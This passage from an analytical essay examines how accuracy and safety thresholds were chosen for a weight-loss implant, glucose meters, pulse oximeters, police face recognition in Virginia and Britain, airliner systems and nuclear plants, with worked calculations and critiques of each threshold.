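The FDA's later summary, republished as Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, explains the margin only by saying that people thought 10 points would "represent a clinically meaningful difference". For the average patient in the trial, 10 points was a little under 10 pounds. The summary does not say what health benefit would begin at 10 points, and blood pressure, cholesterol and similar measures did not improve significantly more with Maestro than with the sham.

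The margin was also harder to meet than it looks, because it applied to the lower end of the interval. A trial of this size had to find a difference of about 15.4 points to pass. A device whose true effect was exactly 10 points, the amount that supposedly mattered, would have failed 97.5 percent of the time. When EnteroMedics planned the trial, it expected an effect of 20 points, well above what it needed. An earlier trial with the same margin had found almost no difference between the groups, which the company attributed to patients not wearing the external power equipment for long enough.

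In June 2014 the panel voted 6 to 2, with one abstention, that Maestro's benefits outweighed its risks, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA panel votes favorably on implanted nerve-blocking device for obesity*. The FDA approved it in January 2015. The margin determined whether the trial counted as a success, but the FDA based its approval on a wider comparison of benefits and risks.

Managed Care's *Latest Weight Loss Device Comes With a Hefty Price* reports that the agency also considered weight differences after the yearlong trial ended. At 18 months the gap had grown to 13.5 points, mainly because sham patients had regained weight. But only 55 percent of the sham group and 72 percent of the Maestro group completed that visit, and investigators had begun telling patients which device they had. The lower end of the interval was 5.7 points, still below the margin.

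### Asking patients what benefit is enough

The FDA also had a survey of what patients wanted. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, questioned 540 American adults with a BMI of at least 30. Respondents chose between hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features. Researchers use this method, called a discrete-choice experiment, to infer how much risk people would accept from the trade-offs they make, rather than asking them directly.

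The choices yield a score for each feature. In an invented example, each 1 percent of body weight lost adds 1 point, the operation and its side effects subtract 5 points, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of death subtracts another 3. Patients would then want the device only if it reduced their weight by at least 8 percent. The scores can also be used to calculate the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss.

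Ho and colleagues built a tool that does both. They reported that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to lose about 10 percent of their body weight and keep it off for five years. They also wrote that the FDA's device centre was using the tool to define the minimum effectiveness of new weight-loss devices. RTI International, which carried out the survey with the FDA, states in *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision* that no patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device before Maestro.

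This is much closer to a derivation than picking a margin that people "thought" was meaningful. The people who would bear the risk set the trade-off themselves, so officials did not have to, and another team could repeat the survey.

It does not show that Maestro was good enough, however. Patients with the implant lost an average of 24.5 pounds in a year, about 10 percent of their starting weight, which seems to match the survey's example. But sham patients lost 16.8 pounds with the same diet and exercise counselling, so the implant itself accounted for 7.7 pounds, or about 3 percent of body weight. The trial also had not followed patients for five years. Maestro meets a 10 percent requirement only if patients count the weight they could have lost through counselling without the implant, which they probably shouldn't.

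The result also depends on which patients are considered. Ho and colleagues used risk-tolerant patients to set the minimum, because a device can be worthwhile for some patients even if it isn't for others. That makes sense for an optional treatment, since cautious patients can refuse it. But it lowers the threshold, and it works only if patients understand how small the benefit is.

Another weakness is that the 10-point margin was in place before the trial, but the FDA used the survey in its decision only after the device had missed that margin. A regulator that consults a new standard only when a product fails the old one will approve too many products, even if the new standard is better. Using the tool to set margins before trials begin would avoid this, but patient preference studies remained rare. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted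 only five completed device decisions that had included patient preference data, and attributed this to uncertainty about how to design the studies and a lack of standard methods.

### Glucose meters: from insulin doses to accuracy

Researchers based an accuracy requirement for blood glucose meters on how patients use the readings. Many people with diabetes choose their insulin dose from a scale that adds a unit or more for each band of blood glucose. A meter error matters if it puts the reading in the wrong band.

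James Boyd and David Bruns simulated this process in *Quality Specifications for Glucose Meters* (2001). They generated thousands of true glucose values, added errors like a meter's, and looked up the insulin dose for both the true value and the reading. Then they counted how often the doses differed.

A simplified calculation shows how this leads to a limit. Suppose each band is 50 mg/dL wide and true values are spread evenly within the bands. The share of wrong doses is then roughly the average error divided by 50. At a glucose level of 200 mg/dL, a meter whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 percent is off by 8 mg/dL on average, so about 16 percent of doses are wrong. Reducing that share to 5 percent requires an average error of 2.5 mg/dL, or a standard deviation of about 1.6 percent.

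Boyd and Bruns's full simulation produced a similar result. For patients to get the intended dose 95 percent of the time, a meter's consistent error and random error both had to be below 1 or 2 percent, depending on the glucose level and the dosing scale.

Regulators and standards bodies adopted much looser limits. The 2013 version of ISO 15197, the international standard for home meters, requires 95 percent of readings to be within 15 percent of the laboratory value when glucose is at least 100 mg/dL, and within 15 mg/dL when it is lower. In its guidance for home meters, the FDA asks for 95 percent of readings within 15 percent and 99 percent within 20 percent. In the simplified example, a meter with exactly 95 percent of readings within 15 percent would put about a quarter of doses in the wrong band.

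Part of the gap arises because the simulation counted any difference in dose as an error, though most errors move a patient by only one band. A unit or two of extra insulin is usually much less dangerous than a reading that hides severely low blood sugar. Boyd and Bruns wrote that the effects of dosage errors on patients needed study. A limit derived from harm, rather than from correct doses as theirs was, would probably allow larger errors. ISO 15197 partly accounts for harm with an additional test, which sorts errors into zones by how dangerous physicians judged them to be.

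Feasibility probably explains much of the rest. A home meter has to work with a drop of blood, a cheap disposable strip and an untrained user, and a limit of 1 or 2 percent could have removed every home meter from the market. That risk is a good reason not to adopt the strict limit, but it does not show that 15 percent is safe.

### Pulse oximeters: an average that hides a group

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. To test one, researchers lower volunteers' oxygen levels under controlled conditions and compare the readings with blood samples. For the usual finger-clip design, FDA guidance from 2013 limits the root-mean-square error to 3 percentage points. Researchers calculate it by squaring the errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

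This metric combines everyone's errors into one number. The guidance recommended at least 10 volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15 percent if that was more, should have dark skin. Suppose that 85 percent of readings come from lighter-skinned volunteers, with a root-mean-square error of 2 points, and 15 percent from darker-skinned volunteers, with an error of 6. The overall error is

√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 6²) ≈ 2.97,

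so the device passes, although its error for darker-skinned people is twice the limit.

Squaring also removes the sign of each error. A reading that is 4 points too low may lead to unnecessary oxygen or another test, while one that is 4 points too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. The limit gives both errors equal weight, which looks neutral but is a judgment about harm, as is a 50 percent threshold in the cost rule.

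Michael Sjoding and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in blood samples taken within ten minutes. Among patients at a Michigan hospital, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements from black patients and 3.6 percent of those from white patients. A doctor who relied on the oximeter would have missed low oxygen about three times as often in black patients.

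In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would enlarge the studies to 150 or more volunteers. Researchers would also assess skin tone directly and check whether accuracy varies with it. The draft would therefore change the metric and the sample as well as the pass mark. Lowering the old limit from 3 points to 2.5 would have failed the device in the example, but a device with an error of 1.5 points for lighter skin and 5 for darker skin would still have passed. Detecting such a gap reliably requires comparing accuracy across skin tones, as it does across demographic groups in face recognition, and two volunteers are too few for that comparison.

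## Face recognition: Virginia's 98 percent rule and British police match scores

Police can use face recognition software to search for an unknown person's face in a database of identified people. In 2022 Virginia passed a law that limited its police to software with "at least 98 percent true positives" in a federal test. British police have relied instead on a cut-off for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. In 2024 they raised the cut-off for their national database to reduce bias, but reversed the change a month later.

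### How a face search works

The software compares the photograph with every photograph in the database and gives each pair a match score, a measure of how alike the two faces are. The operator sets a cut-off, and the software lists as candidates the people whose scores are above it. Officers then compare the faces themselves.

If the person is in the database but scores below the cut-off, the search misses them. If the person is not in the database, every candidate is a false match. A higher cut-off produces fewer false matches and more misses.

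*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, measured this trade-off in the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It added some of these to about 180,000 real custody photographs, then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

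| Cut-off | Right person found, when in the database | False match, when not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Without a cut-off, the software always returns its best matches, so every search for someone who is not in the database produces false matches. Someone could still describe the software as more than 99 percent accurate at this setting. If the pass mark were 98 percent true positives, the software would pass at a cut-off of 0.80 but fail at 0.85, even though false matches are more than ten times rarer at 0.85.

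The size of the database matters too, because each additional photograph is another chance of a false match. The Police National Database has about 19 million searchable images, roughly 106 times as many as the test. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, the 0.2 percent rate at a cut-off of 0.85 would become

1 − (1 − 0.002)^106 ≈ 19 percent.

The real increase would probably be smaller, because some faces produce many false matches and others produce none. But a false match rate from a small database can't be assumed to hold for a large one.

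Most of the volunteers' photographs were also sharp, with the face turned towards the camera. Poorer images can change the range of scores, so the laboratory noted that police may need a different cut-off for each use. They also can't copy a cut-off from another force's software, because each algorithm has its own scale.

### What Virginia's law required

EPIC (2021) reports in *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* that, from July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's prior approval but let the State Police continue using it. A 2022 law replaced this ban and let police use the technology for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a crime victim or a missing person. Police could not cite a match to obtain a search or arrest warrant.

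Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the state's purchasing division could approve only software that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had evaluated in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm had to have reached 98 percent true positives "within one or more datasets relevant to the application" and shown "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

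The law set no maximum for false positives, which is a serious gap because an operator can raise any matcher's true positive rate by lowering the cut-off. The law did not define "minimal", specify the datasets, or specify whether the 98 percent applied to the estimate or to the lower end of its confidence interval. It also did not require police to use the cut-off at which the software had passed.

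An earlier version was stricter about demographic groups. In January 2022, *VA HB1339* (Virginia General Assembly, 2022), a House bill from Republican delegate Jay Leftwich, required 98 percent or better "across all demographic groups". By 9 February, a Senate committee draft (Virginia General Assembly, 2022) had the looser wording that became law.

Suppose an algorithm identifies 99.5 percent of the white people and 93 percent of the black people in a test dataset that is 80 percent white and 20 percent black. Its overall rate is 98.2 percent. It would have failed under Leftwich's wording, but under the final law officials could approve it if they considered a gap of 6.5 percentage points minimal.

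Many people never learned of the change because the official summary kept the old phrase. LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022) reproduces the summary of the Senate bill that became law, including the requirement of 98 percent accuracy "across all demographic groups". Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) repeated the phrase, as did the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a document for training prosecutors and police. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* went further and described a maximum error rate of 2 percent for every group. A legal critique, *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, did point out that a single dataset was enough to meet the standard.

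Even the stricter wording would have missed the largest disparity in the British test, because it concerned only true positives. At a cut-off of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found these results:

| Group | Right person found | False match |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 98.6% | 0.1% |
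| White men | 98.8% | 0.0% |

All six groups are above 98 percent, and the rate for black women is the second highest. Yet among women who were not in the database, searches for black women produced a false match about 100 times as often as searches for white women. Virginia's clause on "minimal performance variations" could have excluded such software only if officials had applied it to false positives, which the law did not require.

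### No stated reason for 98

Leftwich's bill already contained the 98 percent figure in January, and the figure did not change, although much else did. The House voted the Senate bill down in early March, then passed an amended version six days later, 54 to 42. Neither the bills nor the official summary gives a reason for choosing 98 percent.

The sponsors' public statements do not give one either. Senator Scott Surovell, the Democrat who introduced the Senate bill, said that police lineups have a 40 percent error rate, as Fairfax Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto* reports. He told a radio reporter that face recognition was "way more accurate" than the methods police already used, according to WVTF's *Will Governor Youngkin sign a police facial recognition bill* (2022). In VPM News' *Facial Recognition Technology*, he said the government needed "really tight standards" if it was going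 to use the technology to lock people up.

Surovell's comparison with lineups supports allowing face recognition, but it does not justify setting the threshold at 98 percent. A pass mark of 61 percent would be enough just to beat a lineup. The two error rates also measure different things. In a lineup, a witness looks at a few people, one of whom the police already suspect. A database search may compare a face with millions of people whom nobody suspected, so it has far more chances to implicate someone only because they look similar.

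The face recognition industry did not explain the figure either. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) welcomed the law and called NIST's programme the world standard for independent testing. But it acknowledged that the programme was "not currently configured to establish or certify an accuracy standard". NIST measures how algorithms perform under many conditions, and Virginia chose a pass mark for a test that was not designed to provide one.

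The 98 percent figure may describe what good products could already do. The ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), a letter from civil liberties groups urging legislators to reject the bill, treats the technology as having already received a 98 percent score from NIST. Biometric Update, citing the Virginia Mercury, reports that Clearview AI, a vendor with a database of billions of images from the internet, had hired six lobbyists who helped bring about the new law. Neither fact shows who proposed 98. Without an estimate of the harm from misses and false matches, the number is a convention. It also doesn't measure false matches, the error that most worried the bill's opponents.

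### How officials applied the rule

The law required an algorithm to reach 98 percent on only one dataset, but the purchasing division required more datasets. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) states that every approved algorithm reached 98 percent on at least three datasets in tests of database searches, or on at least five in tests of one-to-one comparison.

The second route is a poor fit for police work. In a one-to-one comparison, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at passport control. Police with an unknown suspect need to search a database, which creates many more chances for error. An algorithm could qualify without having reached 98 percent on any of the database searches.

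For database searches, the list of approved algorithms refers to results at "R=1, T=0", meaning that the test counted only the best match (R=1) and used no cut-off (T=0). This makes some sense if an examiner will check the candidates anyway. But it corresponds to the first row of the British table, where every search for someone outside the database returns the wrong person. The state's main accuracy test for these searches therefore could not distinguish software that rarely produces a convincing false match from software that often does.

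Virginia had approved fifteen algorithms by August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. The June 2025 directive includes products from Clearview AI, Idemia and Innovatrics. It instructs police to confirm that they are using the exact algorithm that passed, a sensible precaution because vendors often update their software. It repeats the phrase "minimal performance variations" without giving a figure.

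Opponents doubted that NIST's tests resembled police searches. The ACLU of Virginia and its allies argued that NIST's databases were much smaller than police databases, and that NIST had not measured demographic differences on low-quality surveillance images. The Security Industry Association replied that NIST's datasets were as large as any available to police, with up to 12 million images, and included images of varying quality.

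Twelve million images may well be enough to represent a state's mugshot collection, but not Clearview's billions. The objection about image quality is stronger. Alison Powers of the commission that oversees Virginia's public defenders told VPM News that many algorithms do very well when comparing mugshots, but much worse when one photo is blurry. Requiring a "relevant" dataset was meant to address this problem, but it left officials to decide whether a mugshot test was relevant to a search with a security camera image.

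### Four years with few recorded searches

Virginia's legislature ordered a review of how the law worked in practice, due by November 2025. The review, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), found that no police department had reported any searches in 2023 or 2024. The reviewers had nothing to analyse and made no recommendations.

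A follow-up survey of 199 departments got 154 usable replies. Three departments said they had used face recognition after all. Two had withheld their data to protect investigations, as the law allowed, and the third had not known it had to report. Of the 151 that had not used it, 132 had never considered doing so. Their most common reasons were a lack of money (67 departments), never having thought of it (57) and a lack of staff (37). Only a few mentioned difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules.

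This was a large change from the years before the ban, when Fairfax County alone had used face recognition more than 12,000 times, by Surovell's count. The 98 percent threshold does not seem to have caused the change, since departments could choose from at least 15 approved algorithms. The Virginia State Police stopped using their system in March 2024, and their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) records no searches in 2025. Bristol, a city of fewer than 20,000 people, started using Clearview AI in June 2025, too late for the review.

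The Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022) expired under its own sunset clause on 1 July 2026, ending the 98 percent rule. The Code of Virginia again forbids campus police to buy or use face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it, and the expiry should have the same effect on local police. The State Police may now face fewer restrictions than either group, because the 2021 ban did not cover them and the 2022 rules no longer apply. After four years of the rule, Virginia still has no public evidence about whether 98 percent was too high, too low or the wrong thing to measure.

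### The British cut-off that lasted a month

British police, by contrast, ran many searches, using a cut-off that the public could not see. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches of the Police National Database each month. Officers submit images from sources such as security cameras, doorbells and social media, and the software compares them with photographs taken in custody.

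A Home Office test in 2022 found more false positives among women. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was also more likely to suggest wrong matches for black people and for people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off, at which the bias was much smaller, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey revealed this in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

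Council documents obtained by the two journalists show that the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match each month. According to the documents, the higher cut-off greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now produced results "of limited benefit".

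The fall in matches does not show whether the police were right. A lower cut-off produces more candidates, and false matches count as leads until somebody rules them out. In the laboratory's test, raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 removed all the false matches and lost only about 8 percent of the correct ones. If real searches followed the same pattern, most of the lost leads were probably worthless. But grainy security camera images may produce lower scores even for the right person, so the higher cut-off could have hidden many real suspects. The police could have checked by sampling the lost candidates and counting those that investigators eventually confirmed, but they have not published such a comparison.

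### What the choice of cut-off implies

The cost rule can show what someone would have to believe to prefer one cut-off to another. Suppose that half of all searches are for people who are in the database. The laboratory's figures then give the following:

| Lowering the cut-off | Extra correct matches per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Extra false matches per 1,000 searches for people not in it | Worthwhile if a miss is at least this many times as bad as a false match |
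|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.90 to 0.85 | 55 | 2 | 0.04 |
| From 0.85 to 0.80 | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| From 0.80 to 0.75 | 5 | 104 | 21 |
| From 0.75 to 0.70 | 3 | 195 | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 is easy to justify, but going below 0.80 makes sense only if police believe a missed suspect is at least 21 times as bad as a false match. That might be reasonable in a murder investigation but not in a shoplifting case. If only one search in five is for someone in the database, all the ratios in the last column are four times as high. The numbers would differ for real police images and a database of 19 million, but police could repeat the calculation with their own records.

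A single cut-off also produces different trade-offs for different groups. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 gives 14 more correct matches per 1,000 searches for black women in the database, and 87 more false matches per 1,000 searches for black women outside it. For white women the figures are 18 and 1. The change is therefore worthwhile for white women even if a miss is much less harmful than a false match, but for black women only if a miss is at least about six times as harmful as a false match.

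People falsely matched to a suspect have custody photographs that resemble the suspect's, and they usually belong to the same demographic group as the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of people falsely matched, assuming that the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. At a cut-off of 0.70, black women would make up about 1 percent of the people searched for but 9 percent of the top false matches. White men would make up 69 percent of the people searched for and 29 percent of the top false matches.

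A very high cut-off does not remove every disparity. At 0.90, the software made no false matches in the test, but it found 98 percent of the Asian people in the database, 91 percent of the white people and 87 percent of the black people. The laboratory found these differences statistically significant. Missing more correct matches for black people can harm them, even if it may benefit some suspects, because the same software is also used to search for missing people and help identify the dead.

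At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false matches. This is limited reassurance, because the false match rate was 1.2 percent for black women and zero for white women, and only 60 of the volunteers were black women. As with hiring tests, a larger sample could make the same difference significant. A police force that wants to limit unequal treatment would do better to decide how large a difference it will accept, then run a test big enough to detect a difference of that size.

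### The argument over the reversal

The Home Office's main defence is that the software only suggests candidates. A trained operator must compare the faces, an investigating officer must review any match, and police must look for other evidence before they act. On this view, a false positive does less harm because a score above the cut-off only leads to further checks. Council documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

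This defence depends on how well the human check works. The software searches millions of photographs for the people who look most like the suspect, so a false candidate is likely to be harder to reject than a random stranger. Officers would also have to reject more false candidates in searches for black women than in searches for white men. Wrongful arrests are the most visible harm, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

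Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that false matches also waste police time. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, described a "concerning in-built bias". The campaign group Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police had kept using a system they knew was biased.

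Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on 5 December 2025, and said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which cut-off was in use, but the Home Office said that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in more than 99 percent of searches for people in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the cut-off was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches are large. The same statement says that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

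The higher cut-off was meant to reduce a known bias. The police reversed it because it produced fewer leads, but they didn't show how many of the lost leads were real. They may have been right that they were losing too many suspects. They could also have used different cut-offs for different crimes, giving officers investigating a murder a longer list of candidates than officers investigating a theft.

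The Home Office plans to replace the software in the longer term. It has bought a new algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic differences, and it planned an operational trial for early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the technology, and expected the inspection to begin by the end of March. No results from the trial or the inspection seem to have been published by early December 2026. A better algorithm would ease the trade-off, but police would still have to choose a cut-off.

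### Live cameras in Essex

Essex Police have been more open about how they chose a cut-off for live face recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd for people on a watchlist. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes two independent tests of its algorithm, one by the University of Cambridge and one by the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory reused footage from its 2022 test for the London and South Wales forces, and tried watchlists of 1,800, 18,000 and 180,000 people.

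Both tests found that the algorithm was better at identifying black men on the watchlist than any other group. The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge test but not in the laboratory's. Essex paused its deployments after the Cambridge report, waited for the second report, and settled on a cut-off of 55. The laboratory had found no significant differences in either kind of error at 55, 60 or 65.

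British police also have a national limit for live systems of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. Unlike Virginia's rule, it limits how often the system flags people who are not wanted. Essex gives no reason for the figure, though its system was well below it. The limit does not control what share of alerts are wrong. If 50,000 people walk past the cameras and 10 of them are on the watchlist, a system just within the limit could produce almost 50 false alerts and at most 10 correct ones. An officer who stopped people on those alerts would be wrong more than four times out of five.

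Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, recommended that Essex not set its cut-off above 55, because a higher one would miss offenders who were a threat to the public. He also advised against going below 50 unless there was an exceptional need. Lowering the cut-off to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7 percent and false alarms by 0.23 percent, and he did not think the gain was necessarily worth it.

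The second percentage is much smaller than the first, but it applies to far more people. If both are percentage points and 10 of every 10,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, the lower cut-off would find an extra 0.17 wanted people and cause 23 more false alarms. That is about 135 false alarms for each extra person found, and the increase in false alarms alone would exceed the national limit. Taylor compared the two quantities that the cost rule requires, but he did not say how many extra false alarms he would accept for one more identification.

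## Numerical risk limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

British aviation officials in the 1960s and American nuclear regulators in the 1980s made the best-known attempts to calculate safety thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. Each group stated how much harm it would accept and worked from that towards limits on technical failures.

### One in a billion flight hours

Rule 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations requires any failure that would cause a catastrophe on an airliner to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets this as an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour. It traces the number to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on the supersonic airliner Concorde.

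| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million flight hours | Past accidents, to the nearest power of ten |
| Share due to aircraft systems | 10 percent | Rough estimate |
| Allowance for all systems together | 1 per 10 million hours | Multiplication |
| Possible catastrophic system failures | 100 | Assumption |
| Allowance for each failure | 1 per billion hours | Division |

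Only the first input resembles a measurement. According to the FAA, the British officials "roughly estimated" the 10 percent. They assumed 100 failures because adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft had proved impractical, and giving each failure an equal share was easier. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, presents the 10 percent as historical evidence without mentioning that it was a rough estimate.

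The calculation also depends on a value judgment. The officials allowed Concorde's systems roughly the accident rate they attributed to the systems of existing aircraft. The FAA's account includes no estimate of what a lower rate would have cost or how many lives it would have saved.

With 1,000 possible failures instead of 100, the limit for each would have to be 1 in 10 billion per flight hour. If it stayed at 1 in a billion, the systems could together cause one accident per million hours, as many as all causes combined in the original calculation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a failure at the 1-in-a-billion limit has about a 10 percent chance of occurring at least once among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years, which implies about 100 million flight hours.

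| Possible catastrophic failures | Limit for each that keeps the total at 1 per 10 million hours | Accidents in 100 million hours if each is at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in a billion | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 100 |

The FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen during the entire life of all aircraft of a type. One type of failure with a probability at the limit fits that definition, but 100 of them would cause about ten crashes. Real systems should cause fewer, since many types of failure will be much rarer than the limit. But the FAA lets a manufacturer exceed the limit by a factor of three because the estimates are so uncertain.

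Less serious failures have looser limits. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of passengers, can have a probability of up to about 1 in 10 million per hour. A "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, can have up to about 1 in 100,000. These limits would equalise expected harm if a catastrophe were 100 times as bad as a hazardous failure and 10,000 times as bad as a major one, but the FAA does not justify the gaps between them that way.

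Aviation regulators have never relied on the numbers alone. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Meeting the one-in-a-billion limit is not enough if experience indicates that a failure can happen. The FAA also says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

The number has spread to aircraft that the British officials never considered. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply it to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities. An air taxi may have far more or far fewer than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and air taxis have no long accident record from which to calculate a starting rate. Unless someone repeats the Concorde calculation with figures for air taxis, using one in a billion for them is a convention.

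### One-tenth of one percent

The law that governs American nuclear plants requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, an expert committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set numerical goals, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The Commission adopted its final goals in August 1986, after two drafts and a two-year evaluation.

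The goals begin with a principle, that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals. Two limits make this more precise:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

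About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The limits therefore come to about 5 prompt deaths per 10 million people a year and 2 cancer deaths per million.

The Commission chose 0.1 percent because it considered the ratio low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern." It acknowledged that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had preferred 1 percent, which fits that reason about as well for anyone who considers a 1 percent increase in accident risk too small to worry about. The ratio itself was a matter of judgment, but once it is chosen, anyone can calculate the limits from public statistics.

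Other proposals show how much the limits depended on judgment. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, wanted to limit the most exposed neighbour's yearly risk of death to 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which he considered similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He combined it with a design target of 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the minimum risk from natural hazards.

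The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards compared nuclear power with coal. It cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant and a goal of fewer than two. This comparison is more clearly tied to a real choice, because a country that does not build a nuclear plant may burn coal instead. The Commission kept a comparison with competing sources of electricity in its goals, but gave it no number.

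The 0.1 percent limits also do not depend on how many people live near a plant. A plant at the cancer limit would comply whether it had 10,000 neighbours and caused an average of one death every 50 years, or had a million neighbours and caused two deaths a year. There is no goal for contaminated land or lost property, so an accident that permanently emptied a city without killing anyone would not count against either limit.

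### From deaths to damaged reactors

Estimating deaths requires many assumptions about how a reactor fails, how much radiation escapes and where the wind carries it. Regulators therefore wanted a limit on damage to the reactor itself, and the usual one is a core damage frequency of less than 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor. Core damage means that the fuel has overheated badly, as it did at Three Mile Island, whether or not much radiation escapes.

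The Advisory Committee proposed this number in 1980 as a goal for large-scale melting of fuel. The NRC adopted the 0.1 percent limits later, so it did not calculate the number from them. The committee wanted a separate limit on releases after a melt because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower melting frequency with high confidence, given possible earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. The Atomic Industrial Forum supported the same number for a different reason. It wanted no more than one accident as serious as Three Mile Island in several decades across all reactors. With 200 reactors, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year means one such accident every 50 years.

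The Commission included the figure in its drafts, left it out of the final goals in 1986, and endorsed it in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". It had also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1990 it thought this limit was within a factor of ten of the health limits. When NRC staff did the calculation, they found that the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits under any definition of a large release. The Commission gave up on defining a large release in 1993.

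Staff instead combined the core damage limit with a second limit, under which the containment building should fail in no more than 1 in 10 core damage accidents. Together these allow one serious release per reactor every 100,000 years. If all prompt deaths came from such releases, a plant would stay within the 0.1 percent limit as long as an average neighbour's chance of dying in one was below 5 percent. The Advisory Committee considered the two limits an adequate substitute for the health limits. The working numbers are thus roughly consistent with the goals, although nobody derived them from the goals.

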